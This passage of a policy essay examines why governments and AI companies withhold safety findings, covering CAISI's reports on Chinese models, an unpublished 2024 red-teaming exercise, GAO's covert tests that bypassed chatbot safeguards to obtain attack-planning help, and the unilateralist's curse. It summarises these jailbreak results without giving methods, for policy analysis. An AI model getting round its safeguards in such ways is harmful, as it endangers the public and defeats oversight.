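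The next DeepSeek report shows that this is practical. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May, without a comment from the secretary. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas by DeepSeek's own figures it was level with models about two months old. CAISI also reported a result that favoured China: V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which helps to answer the suspicion that a government will pick tests on which its rival does badly. Chinese officials might still have disliked the report, but they would have had less to complain about.

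It is hard to name a concrete loss that the first report risked. China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing research bodies that launched in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that its main function was to represent China in international discussions. The association did not test advanced models itself, but some of its members did, examining among other things whether models could advise users on making dangerous chemicals. Publication would have caused a real loss if it had ended an exchange of such results.

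In June 2025, before CAISI had published anything on DeepSeek, Singer and his co-authors already expected engagement with the United States to be difficult. Their reasons were CAISI's uncertain future, the American administration's emphasis on opportunity over safety, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. So there was little cooperation to lose in September 2025, and much of what was lacking would have been lacking even without the report. Singer and his co-authors also thought that the Chinese government backed the association mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. If so, the government has a reason to stay in those discussions after an unfavorable report, but it may also mind public humiliation more.

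Publication can be a form of cooperation. On 23 July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a week after its release and four days before its weights were due to become public. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Just Security argues that joint tests make it harder for Beijing to dismiss later restrictions as American protectionism. If either government had withheld the report to avoid offending China, it might have annoyed its partner.

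Two months later the United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Blunt public findings about Chinese models did not prevent that agreement, though the reports may still have done diplomatic damage, since the two governments might have agreed to more without them. Reviewers also now have a channel to protect that did not exist in 2025. A claim that a report would endanger it would at least meet the requirement to name a specific loss, and so would deserve a closer look than the same claim a year earlier.

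### What rival states might share

Researchers from both countries have tried to work out which safety information rivals could exchange. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and produced a list of research priorities, published in *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The contributors, who included people from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, OpenAI and Anthropic, took part as individuals. One of the planners, Lan Xue of Tsinghua, is a leading figure in the Chinese association.

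They describe "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would want to share widely for their own benefit, even with competitors. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. Candidates in AI include some risk evaluations, risk-management standards, verification methods, and carefully defined thresholds for when a risk requires action. They reason that every country suffers when AI causes an accident or helps a criminal.

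By this reasoning, information is suitable to share when it serves a common interest and gives away little competitive advantage. Some material is too sensitive to share. Song and colleagues want test materials kept secure so that developers cannot train their models to pass, and they want outside auditors to work in ways that protect trade secrets and prevent model theft. CAISI's V4 Pro report roughly follows this division. It gives the model's score on PortBench, a software test CAISI built, but the test itself is not public.

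The consensus is less help with the hardest diplomatic case, in which one state publishes something unflattering about another's product, because sharing a threshold embarrasses nobody. Aviation has a practice for this case, although the consensus does not discuss it. Under the international rules on air accidents, the investigating country sends its draft report to the country that built the aircraft, which normally has 60 days to comment. That country can correct errors and prepare its response, but it cannot veto the report. A government that tests foreign AI models could do something similar in less time.

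### The missing censorship results

As of November 2026, no reviewer is publicly known to have withheld an AI finding expressly on diplomatic grounds, so there is no known AI case in which this ground was openly tested. It may have happened without becoming public, because a reviewer can refuse privately and officials can keep their reasons secret.

The closest possible example of withholding on diplomatic grounds concerns censorship, which is not a dangerous capability but is probably the subject on which Beijing is most sensitive. CAISI (2025), an evaluation of 12 December, still included scores for how closely models followed Communist Party positions. CAISI's V4 Pro report of May 2026 had no such scores, and neither did its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a full report on another Chinese model with sections on capabilities, cyberattacks, hijacking and safeguards. The White House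 halted CAISI's public reports in June, after the V4 Pro report, so the halt cannot explain the change.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an explanation in August. Khanna (2026) complained of a "refusal to publish" these findings and asked whether CAISI would test for propaganda and censorship in future. His letter did not suggest a diplomatic motive. The critics in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) have a different worry, that officials will mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry.

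A diplomatic motive is conceivable because the results disappeared in the months before the September summit. But in July the government was still publishing findings that Kimi K3's safeguards had failed and that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than American models did. An administration trying to avoid offending China would probably have withheld those too. CAISI also may not have run the censorship tests on the newer models, in which case there was no finding to withhold.

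The administration's AI plan, as Khanna quotes it, directs CAISI to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". That wording lets officials withhold results without giving a reason. They would have had to describe the damage from disclosure if they had classified the same results on foreign-relations grounds.

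## Why two sets of US government AI test results went unpublished

US officials have withheld the results of government AI tests at least twice without giving a reason, so outsiders have to infer the reason from what was withheld and when. The government never published a report on an October 2024 exercise that found 139 ways to get around the safeguards of AI products. In June 2026, the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Security or politics could explain either decision.

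### The red-teaming exercise of October 2024

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In autumn 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, piloted a testing programme called ARIA with a nonprofit, Humane Intelligence. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round of red teaming, which any adult living in the United States could join online. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make three language models give harmful advice about food, get travel facts wrong or reveal the plots of films.

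The organisers chose the red team for a second round from the 30 highest scorers. This round took place in person at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Two teams attacked office software submitted by four companies, including a video generator and a tool that answers questions about documents. They tried to trigger failures in six categories of risk. They also had to judge whether a NIST guide to the risks of generative AI was useful for this kind of testing.

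About 40 researchers found the 139 ways round the safeguards in two days, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Readers could learn little from that number alone, because it depends on how many people tried and for how long. The verdict on NIST's guide would probably have been more useful to companies, which could have used it to plan their own tests.

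One participant has described the exercise in two blog posts. *Red Teaming 2* recalls conversations there with people from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency, the White House science office, Microsoft and Meta. *unofficial publication* (2025) adds that the participants wrote a report on "the vulnerabilities and exploits we deployed" and that it never appeared. The post gives no reason beyond the date, January 2025, and an invitation to "draw your own conclusions". This is good evidence that the report existed and stayed unpublished, but the participant, like everyone else outside the government, was guessing about the motive.

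The only inside account of the motive comes from unnamed sources, who told *Wired* in August 2025 that NIST had held back several AI documents, including this one, for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. The fear is plausible, since Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office. If the sources are right, Biden's officials withheld the report to avoid political harm before Trump's officials took over. The new officials could have released it later but apparently did not.

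A reviewer could also have made a case based on misuse, because the report described working exploits. The participant was struck that plain English was often enough to get round the safeguards, and that developers now had to worry about "a humanities Ph.D." That makes the exploits easy to copy, but also easy to discover without the report. In any case, predicted misuse would justify cutting only the exploits, because the report's opinion on NIST's guide would not help an attacker.

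In November 2025, with Trump in office, NIST published *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), a report on the pilot with the meal plans and film spoilers. This is evidence against a ban on anything connected with ARIA. But a chatbot revealing a film's ending would concern neither an intelligence agency nor a politician, so publishing that part of the programme is consistent with either explanation for withholding the other part.

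A month earlier, Kennedy and colleagues still called the sponsor of the Arlington event "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although they thank "our colleagues at NIST" in their paper. They describe how the event worked but do not report the 139 failures. Perhaps someone asked them to be discreet, or perhaps they were being careful with a partner they hoped to work with again.

If officials did fear a clash with their successors, they may have misjudged them. The Decoder points out that new federal guidelines later called for the same kind of testing.

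### How CAISI stopped publishing

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade the government's AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. He complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported. His department assigned CAISI to lead *unclassified* evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI was therefore well placed to test dangerous capabilities and publish the results.

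CAISI probably told the public about only a minority of its tests. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, ExecutiveGov reported, citing NIST. That figure counts completed evaluations, though some accounts treat it as the number of published reports. NIST's earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So a good deal of CAISI's work was private before anyone told it to stop publishing.

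The first item removed was a Commerce Department announcement on 5 May that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let CAISI test their models before release. Within a week the page was gone and nobody would explain why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Unnamed people later said that the White House had ordered the removal while it finished an executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times. The announcement contained no test results, so predicted misuse cannot explain its removal. The White House may have wanted to avoid announcing arrangements that the order might change.

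Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects military networks, had to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to those models.

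The order requires the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd, the Republican senator who asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, read this as letting the NSA's director decide when to share. A more natural reading is that the director decides only which models are covered, and the text does not make clear who judges what is appropriate. The order also does not mention CAISI or require anyone to stop publishing. The secret benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities, so the order gives no reason to withhold findings about biology or what a model costs to run.

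A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported the instruction to stop, citing unnamed sources. They said officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had asked CAISI to halt its public assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI could continue testing privately. The sources also described a struggle over who controls testing. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing, and they saw the halt as an attempt to gain more say. A White House spokeswoman said the administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross, but did not explain the halt.

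In late June CAISI gained support from people who did not object to the order. Budd agreed that the NSA should help to assess models and asked only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would let it withhold the dangerous parts. The day before his letter, a House committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The vote was unanimous, and the bill would double CAISI's budget to $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director and one of the two officials Budd had written to, told the committee in July that CAISI needed more resources to recruit testers, but more resources might not lead it to publish more.

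The halt was also incomplete at first, since the reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July.

The White House finished its framework for voluntary testing by the start of August but kept it secret too. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported no sign of a release date. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, asked the White House to release the framework.

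Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November. Budd had already asked in June. By November the unit had a new name, CAISSI, and no permanent director. Two former officials, who would not be named, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit. Some people thought closer contact with the president might bring it more money and prominence, but critics feared political interference with its findings. By late November there was no public sign that its reports had resumed.

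### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The best argument for secrecy is that a state may benefit from knowing what an AI model can do in an attack. Suppose the NSA discovers that an unreleased model can break into a type of server that a rival's armed forces use. The agency can exploit the weakness and privately warn American owners of those servers. If it publishes the finding, the rival will repair its servers. A Semafor opinion column makes this case for the testing framework, calling a head start on offensive and defensive capabilities "something you'd want to keep private anyway".

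This justifies withholding details about an unreleased model, because rivals can't test it themselves. The argument weakens once the model is public because rivals can then measure its general score, as with the router report. The government might still have good reason to hide a specific weakness that the model had found.

Publishing embarrassing results could also lead developers to withhold their models, since the framework is voluntary, and the government would then learn less about the threat. But this would justify confidentiality only for tests that depend on a company's help, and CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to download its models. OpenAI, whose permission CAISI did need, lobbied to preserve CAISI's power, although it may have valued the private testing more than the public reports.

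The public loses a shared baseline, meaning results from one tester that developers, researchers and customers can all compare with their own. Companies choose their own tests and have a stake in the results. DeepSeek, for example, rated its V4 Pro model much closer to the frontier than CAISI did. A customer who has only the company's figure might choose the wrong model. Researchers also lose a way to check their methods, because they can't see whether government testers get the same result.

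Semafor's columnist accepts that secret tests do not inspire confidence and that nobody would approve medicines or cars that way, but argues that the government doesn't have much to hide yet because private laboratories know far more about AI safety. That may be true of the new framework, but CAISI had already published useful results, so not publishing more was a loss.

Withholding the framework is harder to defend than withholding a result. The government has reason to keep the exact test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them. It could still publish the kinds of capability it tests for and what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Without that information, as CBS News pointed out, outsiders can't tell what standard the companies are supposed to meet.

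### Signs of a pretext

A pretext is a reason that officials give because it sounds better than the real one. Outsiders can rarely prove that a reason is a pretext, but four signs can help them check whether the decision fits the stated reason.

| Sign | October 2024 report | CAISI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Officials withhold harmless results too | Yes, including the verdict on NIST's own guide | Mostly, although reports on two Chinese models came out in July |
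| They give no reason | No public reason known | Only through unnamed sources, who said the order had to be implemented first |
| They set no end date | None known | The reported reason implied an end around August, but the halt continued |
| The people deciding have a stake | Officials about to get new political superiors, if the sources are right | An official competing for control of AI testing, if the sources are right |

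How much the government withheld is probably the best clue to why, because it has shown that it can separate dangerous material from the rest. On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released a report on covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators bypassed the safeguards on all four and got usable help with planning a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO withheld the prompts and the methods used to bypass the safeguards. GAO also left out the attack recipes and did not say which chatbot produced which plan, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

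GAO published its conclusion even though it was at least as alarming as most of what CAISI had published. Leaving the names out of the detailed findings protected the companies from comparison, but GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the products. Each chatbot had faced only one of the two scenarios. GAO answers to Congress, so the White House could not simply tell it to stop.

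Sorting safe results from dangerous ones takes time, and CAISI is a small unit, so officials setting up a new classified process might reasonably have imposed a blanket halt for a few weeks until they knew which results they could publish. This innocent explanation becomes less convincing with every month that passes.

The July exceptions are harder to interpret. The Kimi K3 report compared that model with the most capable American ones in a simulated network attack. Officials worried about revealing offensive cyber capability should have wanted to withhold that comparison. They may have allowed the report to be published because it made American models look better than a Chinese one, which would be a political reason. But the British institute co-wrote the report and could perhaps have published it anyway, so the Americans may have had little choice.

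The officials' silence about their reasons is weaker evidence, because someone with a genuine secret can't explain it fully and a press office may ignore questions out of habit. Officials could still have said briefly whether they were worried about hackers, foreign intelligence services or the companies' trade secrets. They also gave an informal instruction instead of classifying the reports, which avoided the legal limits on classification, including the ban on using it to hide embarrassing information.

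The missing end date matters more because the sources said the halt would last while the government implemented the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, the benchmarking process and the voluntary framework were both due by 1 August, and the White House finished the framework at about that time. CAISI still wasn't publishing in November. The government has not said whether the benchmarking process is ready, so it may have run late. If it didn't, either the sources were wrong about the condition or officials found another reason to continue the halt.

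An official's stake in the outcome proves little by itself. The national cyber director is an obvious person to ask about cyber secrets, and anyone with his responsibilities would have some interest in who runs the tests. The stake matters more when nobody without one reviews the decision. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. Because the president's new Super Intelligence Force is under the director of national intelligence, the people closest to these decisions increasingly come from agencies where secrecy is normal.

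By these signs, withholding the October 2024 report looks like a political decision, because the only reported reason is political and a security reason would have justified withholding only part of it. That conclusion depends on *Wired*'s unnamed sources. CAISI's case is more mixed, because Cairncross could sincerely want to keep cyber findings from America's rivals and also want control of the testing. His security reason would justify withholding detailed results on what unreleased American models can do in an attack, but not biology scores or price comparisons for models that are already public.

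## Whether reviewers may replace the authors' judgement with their own

A reviewer with no hidden motive can still disagree with the authors about how dangerous a finding is. Suppose the router evaluator concludes that naming the router would help its owners more than it would help criminals, and explains why. The reviewer reads the explanation carefully and concludes the opposite. A policy that only promises a review of the risks, as the sentence quoted earlier from Google's policy does, doesn't settle whose judgement prevails.

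### Three standards of review

The least intrusive standard is to check only the authors' process. The reviewer asks whether the authors considered who might misuse the work, what that person would gain, and whether anyone has warned the manufacturer. If they considered these questions, the paper goes ahead, even if the reviewer thinks they reached the wrong answer.

Under deference, the reviewer also examines the answer but accepts it unless it is unreasonable, meaning that no careful and informed person could have reached it on the evidence. The reviewer could reject an evaluator's claim that nobody would ever copy commands from a published transcript, but would have to accept a judgement that naming the router did slightly more good than harm, because the evidence supports either view.

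Under substitution of judgement, the reviewer decides the question afresh. The authors' assessment counts as evidence, perhaps very good evidence, but the reviewer may reject it simply because their own estimate differs.

The choice of standard matters most in close cases. If the evaluator had never thought about the unpatched flaws in the transcripts, a reviewer could stop the report under any of the three standards, although a process check would only send it back for more thought. But a reviewer who disagrees with the evaluator about the router's name can withhold it only by substituting their own judgement.

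### What judges may do to an agency

American judges face a similar choice when they review the decisions of government agencies. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the federal road-safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, then withdrawn the requirement before it took effect. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a court "is not to substitute its judgment for that of the agency", but that the agency must still "examine the relevant data and articulate a satisfactory explanation for its action". The Court found that the agency had not done so.

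All the justices ruled against the agency on airbags because it had given no explanation for dropping them. They split five to four over automatic belts that people could detach. Rehnquist, writing for the four, thought the agency's reasoning about those belts was acceptable. He added that the agency could still withdraw the whole standard if it gave a rational explanation. The ruling therefore required the agency to reconsider its decision, but didn't require it to mandate airbags.

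The split suggests that a missing explanation is much easier to recognise than an unreasonable one. A reviewer who promises to overrule authors only when they are unreasonable will still have arguments about what "unreasonable" means.

The court also required more explanation from an agency that changes course than from one that never acted. The H5N1 board did well by that measure because it explained why it had changed its mind. The White House did badly because it gave no public reason for ending CAISI's practice of publishing.

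The analogy with courts fails in three ways. Judges defer to an agency partly because a legislature gave it the decision, but nobody gave the router evaluator authority over the safety of waterworks. A court can also order an agency to reconsider, but a reviewer who defers to a bad assessment of a pathogen recipe cannot get the recipe back once it is published. Both differences are reasons for a reviewer to defer less than a court would. The third is a reason to defer more, because a company's reviewer works for the company that the finding may embarrass, while judges seldom have a stake in the products they rule on.

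It is also unclear whether the authors or the reviewer correspond to the agency. When a government office withholds a finding, the office is the decision-maker, and a court would ask whether its reasons were good enough. The US Trade Representative won the case about the negotiating paper on this basis. A rule against substituting judgement can therefore limit a court's power to overrule the reviewer while still letting the reviewer overrule the authors. The most useful part to borrow is the duty to examine the evidence and explain the decision, which authors and reviewers could both reasonably accept.

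### The arguments for and against substitution

The argument for letting the reviewer decide afresh runs as follows:

1. Authors gain from publishing, so they tend to underrate the danger.
2. They may not know what attackers are planning or already have.
3. If they are wrong, other people suffer the harm.
4. The reviewer would judge the danger better.

Authors' strong incentive to publish doesn't show that a particular assessment of theirs is wrong. A researcher quoted in ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* called a ban on publishing "a career killer". But the scientists who used a drug-discovery model to generate toxic molecules also stood to gain from a striking paper, and they cut details before the journal asked them to.

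The claim about attackers is strong when the reviewer is a security agency. The agency might know that a criminal gang is already looking for a way into this type of router, which the evaluator could not find out alone. A journal editor or a company's public relations team has no such knowledge. But a reviewer who has it can often share it with the authors, who may then change their minds.

Neither authors nor most reviewers bear the harm. It falls on the people who drink the town's water, who would also suffer if nobody warned the waterworks. That authors don't bear the harm is therefore a better reason to give those people some say in the decision, perhaps through a public body, than to let any particular reviewer decide.

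So the argument depends on the claim that the reviewer would judge better than the authors, and there are three main objections to it. Reviewers usually know the work less well than its authors. They are blamed if someone misuses a paper they approved, but hardly ever if harm occurs because they withheld a paper that would have warned people. They also have interests of their own, such as selling a product or protecting a minister.

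A reviewer can largely fix the lack of knowledge by talking to the authors, as the H5N1 board did. Blame is harder to fix. The authors' bias towards publishing and the reviewer's bias towards caution can cancel out only if neither side has the last word. If the reviewer has it, the reviewer's bias decides the close cases. Self-interest is the most serious objection because neither more information nor more discussion removes it, but it doesn't always apply. An AI company that reviews its employees' paper on a rare virus may have no commercial stake in the result, and then its judgement deserves more trust than it would on a paper about its own chatbot.

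### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Whether the reviewer would judge better also depends on what the reviewer and the authors disagree about. One test is whether they would still disagree if they accepted the same probabilities. Kidder and Bethe's correspondence about the hydrogen bomb was mostly a dispute about facts, namely what a foreign scientist could work out from published articles.

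Suppose the evaluator and the reviewer agree that naming the router would, on average, prevent two attacks and cause one. The evaluator wants to publish because that would mean one fewer attack. The reviewer refuses because they think they would be partly responsible for an attack that publication caused, but not for the two that it would have prevented. They disagree about whether causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which is a question of values that more evidence about routers couldn't settle.

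On questions of fact, the person with the relevant evidence should usually prevail, and that person can differ between parts of the same report. For example, it would make sense for a security agency to defer to the evaluator on what the model did in 40 attempts, and for the evaluator to defer to the agency on who is attacking routers, which the agency knows more about, whatever their formal powers.

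Technical knowledge gives neither authors nor reviewers special authority on questions of value. An employer can decide what appears under its own name, but that doesn't entitle it to decide how much danger a town should accept in return for a warning. A legislature or a public body with a legal mandate has a better claim to make that decision. It could settle some of these questions in advance, for example by ruling that nobody may publish a working attack on unpatched equipment until the manufacturer has had 90 days to write a patch. Reviewers would then only have to decide whether a report contained such an attack.

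Reviewers can present an objection about values as one about facts, because "someone could misuse this" sounds more objective than "I don't want to be responsible". Asking the reviewer for a rough probability of misuse helps to expose this. If the authors answer every point and the reviewer's estimate never changes, the estimate probably wasn't the real reason for the objection.

### The unilateralist's curse

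A well-known argument against leaving the decision to authors applies even if they are unselfish and careful. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but their estimates of it contain random errors. If the step is a bad idea, most of them will see that, but it will still be taken if just one member overestimates the benefits enough, which is more likely in a larger group. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

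If each of *N* people wrongly decides to act with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose that ten teams have the same finding, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each team independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one team publishes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

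Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence and try to agree, although sharing a dangerous finding may itself be dangerous. They can also take a majority vote or leave the decision to an existing institution, and neither requires them to change their opinions ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting, though that person could still make mistakes.

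A person can also correct for the curse on their own, by requiring a larger estimated benefit before acting. Their decision makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against acting, and in that case the others' restraint is evidence that the person is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the typical error in an estimate is 1. Someone who is the only person able to act should do so whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If two people are able to act, the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1.

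This is a good argument for coordination across a field, but a weaker one for a single reviewer acting alone. If a reviewer prevents one of the ten teams from publishing, the chance of release falls only from 65% to about 61%. To bring it down to 10%, one person or body would have to decide for all ten, and few reviewers can do that. Journals can come closer by agreeing on common rules. Bostrom and colleagues think the screening procedures journals adopted in the early 2000s may have helped in this way.

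The argument also works only if several teams have the finding. That is plausible for the router, because anyone can test a public model, but much less so for an unreleased model that only one outside team has permission to test.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that people would have done better by conforming in the past. Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to leak.

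They accept that if a group is already biased against acting alone, conformity would make the bias worse. They think modern science may have little such bias, since scientists win prizes for originality. That seems right for a university professor, but less so for a company researcher who needs several people's permission to publish and can be fired for publishing without it.

### The mirror problem with vetoes

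The curse also works in reverse when any single member of a group can stop something. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he has to stay.

Suppose a finding is worth publishing, but five reviewers at a company can each veto it, one each from the legal, security, policy, communications and product teams. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one of them blocks the paper is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

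The same correction applies to a reviewer who would be the only one to object. That reviewer should treat the other four approvals as evidence that their own estimate of the danger is too high, and should require a bigger margin before refusing.

Both calculations assume that people make mistakes independently. If all five reviewers rely on the same misleading briefing, they will tend to be wrong about the same papers, and the chance of a wrongful block will be closer to 10% than to 41%. Teams that share training and assumptions will also tend to make the same mistake, so 65% may be too high. The figures show that adding careful people can make a bad decision more likely if any one of them can act or refuse alone, but neither figure is an estimate of what happens in practice.

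For findings about unreleased models, vetoes are probably a bigger problem than unilateral publication, because few teams can obtain such findings and several people may have to approve their publication.

### Google's review of sensitive topics

An employer can apply whichever standard of review it likes. In 2020 Google began an extra round of review for papers on dozens of subjects, including China, Iran and bias in its own services, according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on some of these subjects. Google warned staff on an internal page that seemingly harmless projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", a list that doesn't name misuse, though "ethical" might cover it.

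The reporters Dave and Dastin found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to present its technology negatively. One paper was about systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's. A draft raised concerns that these systems could spread disinformation, treat people unfairly and contribute to political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The published paper said instead that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed every reference to Google's products.

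Changing a conclusion in this way can be worse than blocking the paper. If a company turns a warning into reassurance, readers may end up less well informed than if they had read nothing. They will trust the reassurance because it appears to come from scientists, and they have no way of knowing that the draft was different.

In another paper, closer to a dangerous-capability finding, researchers found that an AI system could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a *Harry Potter* novel. Reviewers and researchers exchanged more than 100 emails about the paper. According to someone familiar with the matter, a draft explained how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law, and the authors removed that passage after the review. Google then published the finding.

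This cut did much less harm than what happened to the recommendation paper. The technical result stayed in the paper, so a lawyer who read it could still work out the legal risk, and computer scientists are not the best people to advise on privacy law. But the cut removed the part that could create legal trouble for Google and kept the part that might interest someone who wanted to extract personal data, so it does not look like a response to predicted misuse.

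Margaret Mitchell, then a senior scientist at Google, said that blocking publication on grounds not in line with "high-quality peer review" becomes censorship. This is a fair criticism of the instruction about tone, but it goes too far as a general rule, because a paper can be excellent science and still contain an attack that nobody has patched.

### DeepMind's embargoes and OpenAI's economists

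In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) recounts that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. If each of those colleagues could refuse, one could veto a paper that the others wanted to publish.

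Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to ITdaily, DeepMind blocked research on other companies' flaws because it didn't want to appear "hostile". That concern is neither about predicted misuse nor about diplomatic harm, since no government was involved. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

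An earlier case shows that the company could have handled a rival's flaw differently. In 2023 a team led by DeepMind found that it could extract some of ChatGPT's training data. According to SC Media's *What can you get for $200?*, the team told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after OpenAI had issued a patch. A reviewer worried about misuse could have asked for the same 90 days in the later case. If the later flaw could not be fixed, that might have justified a longer wait, but fear of seeming hostile would not.

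In December 2025, *Wired* reported a different kind of dispute, over OpenAI's economic research. The findings included data on jobs that AI might replace, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. The data scientist Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, was one of the people who left OpenAI. In the internal reply described earlier, Jason Kwon appealed to the company's responsibility for outcomes, not to any error in the findings or any risk of misuse.

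That dispute is mainly about values, so OpenAI's knowledge of its own technology doesn't settle it. The company may choose what to publish in its own name. But if only OpenAI has the data, that choice also determines whether anyone else learns the result, and economists who leave presumably can't take the data with them.

In all three cases, much of the evidence comes from unnamed or former employees, some of whom left unhappy. The Google case is the best documented because the reporters saw a draft they could compare with the published paper.

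### Outside evaluators in 2026

By autumn 2026 companies were having the same argument with outsiders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators working inside them could publish. The two said the companies feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

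Ten days later Anthropic announced terms for METR under which it cannot replace METR's judgement with its own on the main points. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, although it can require narrowly defined redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report.

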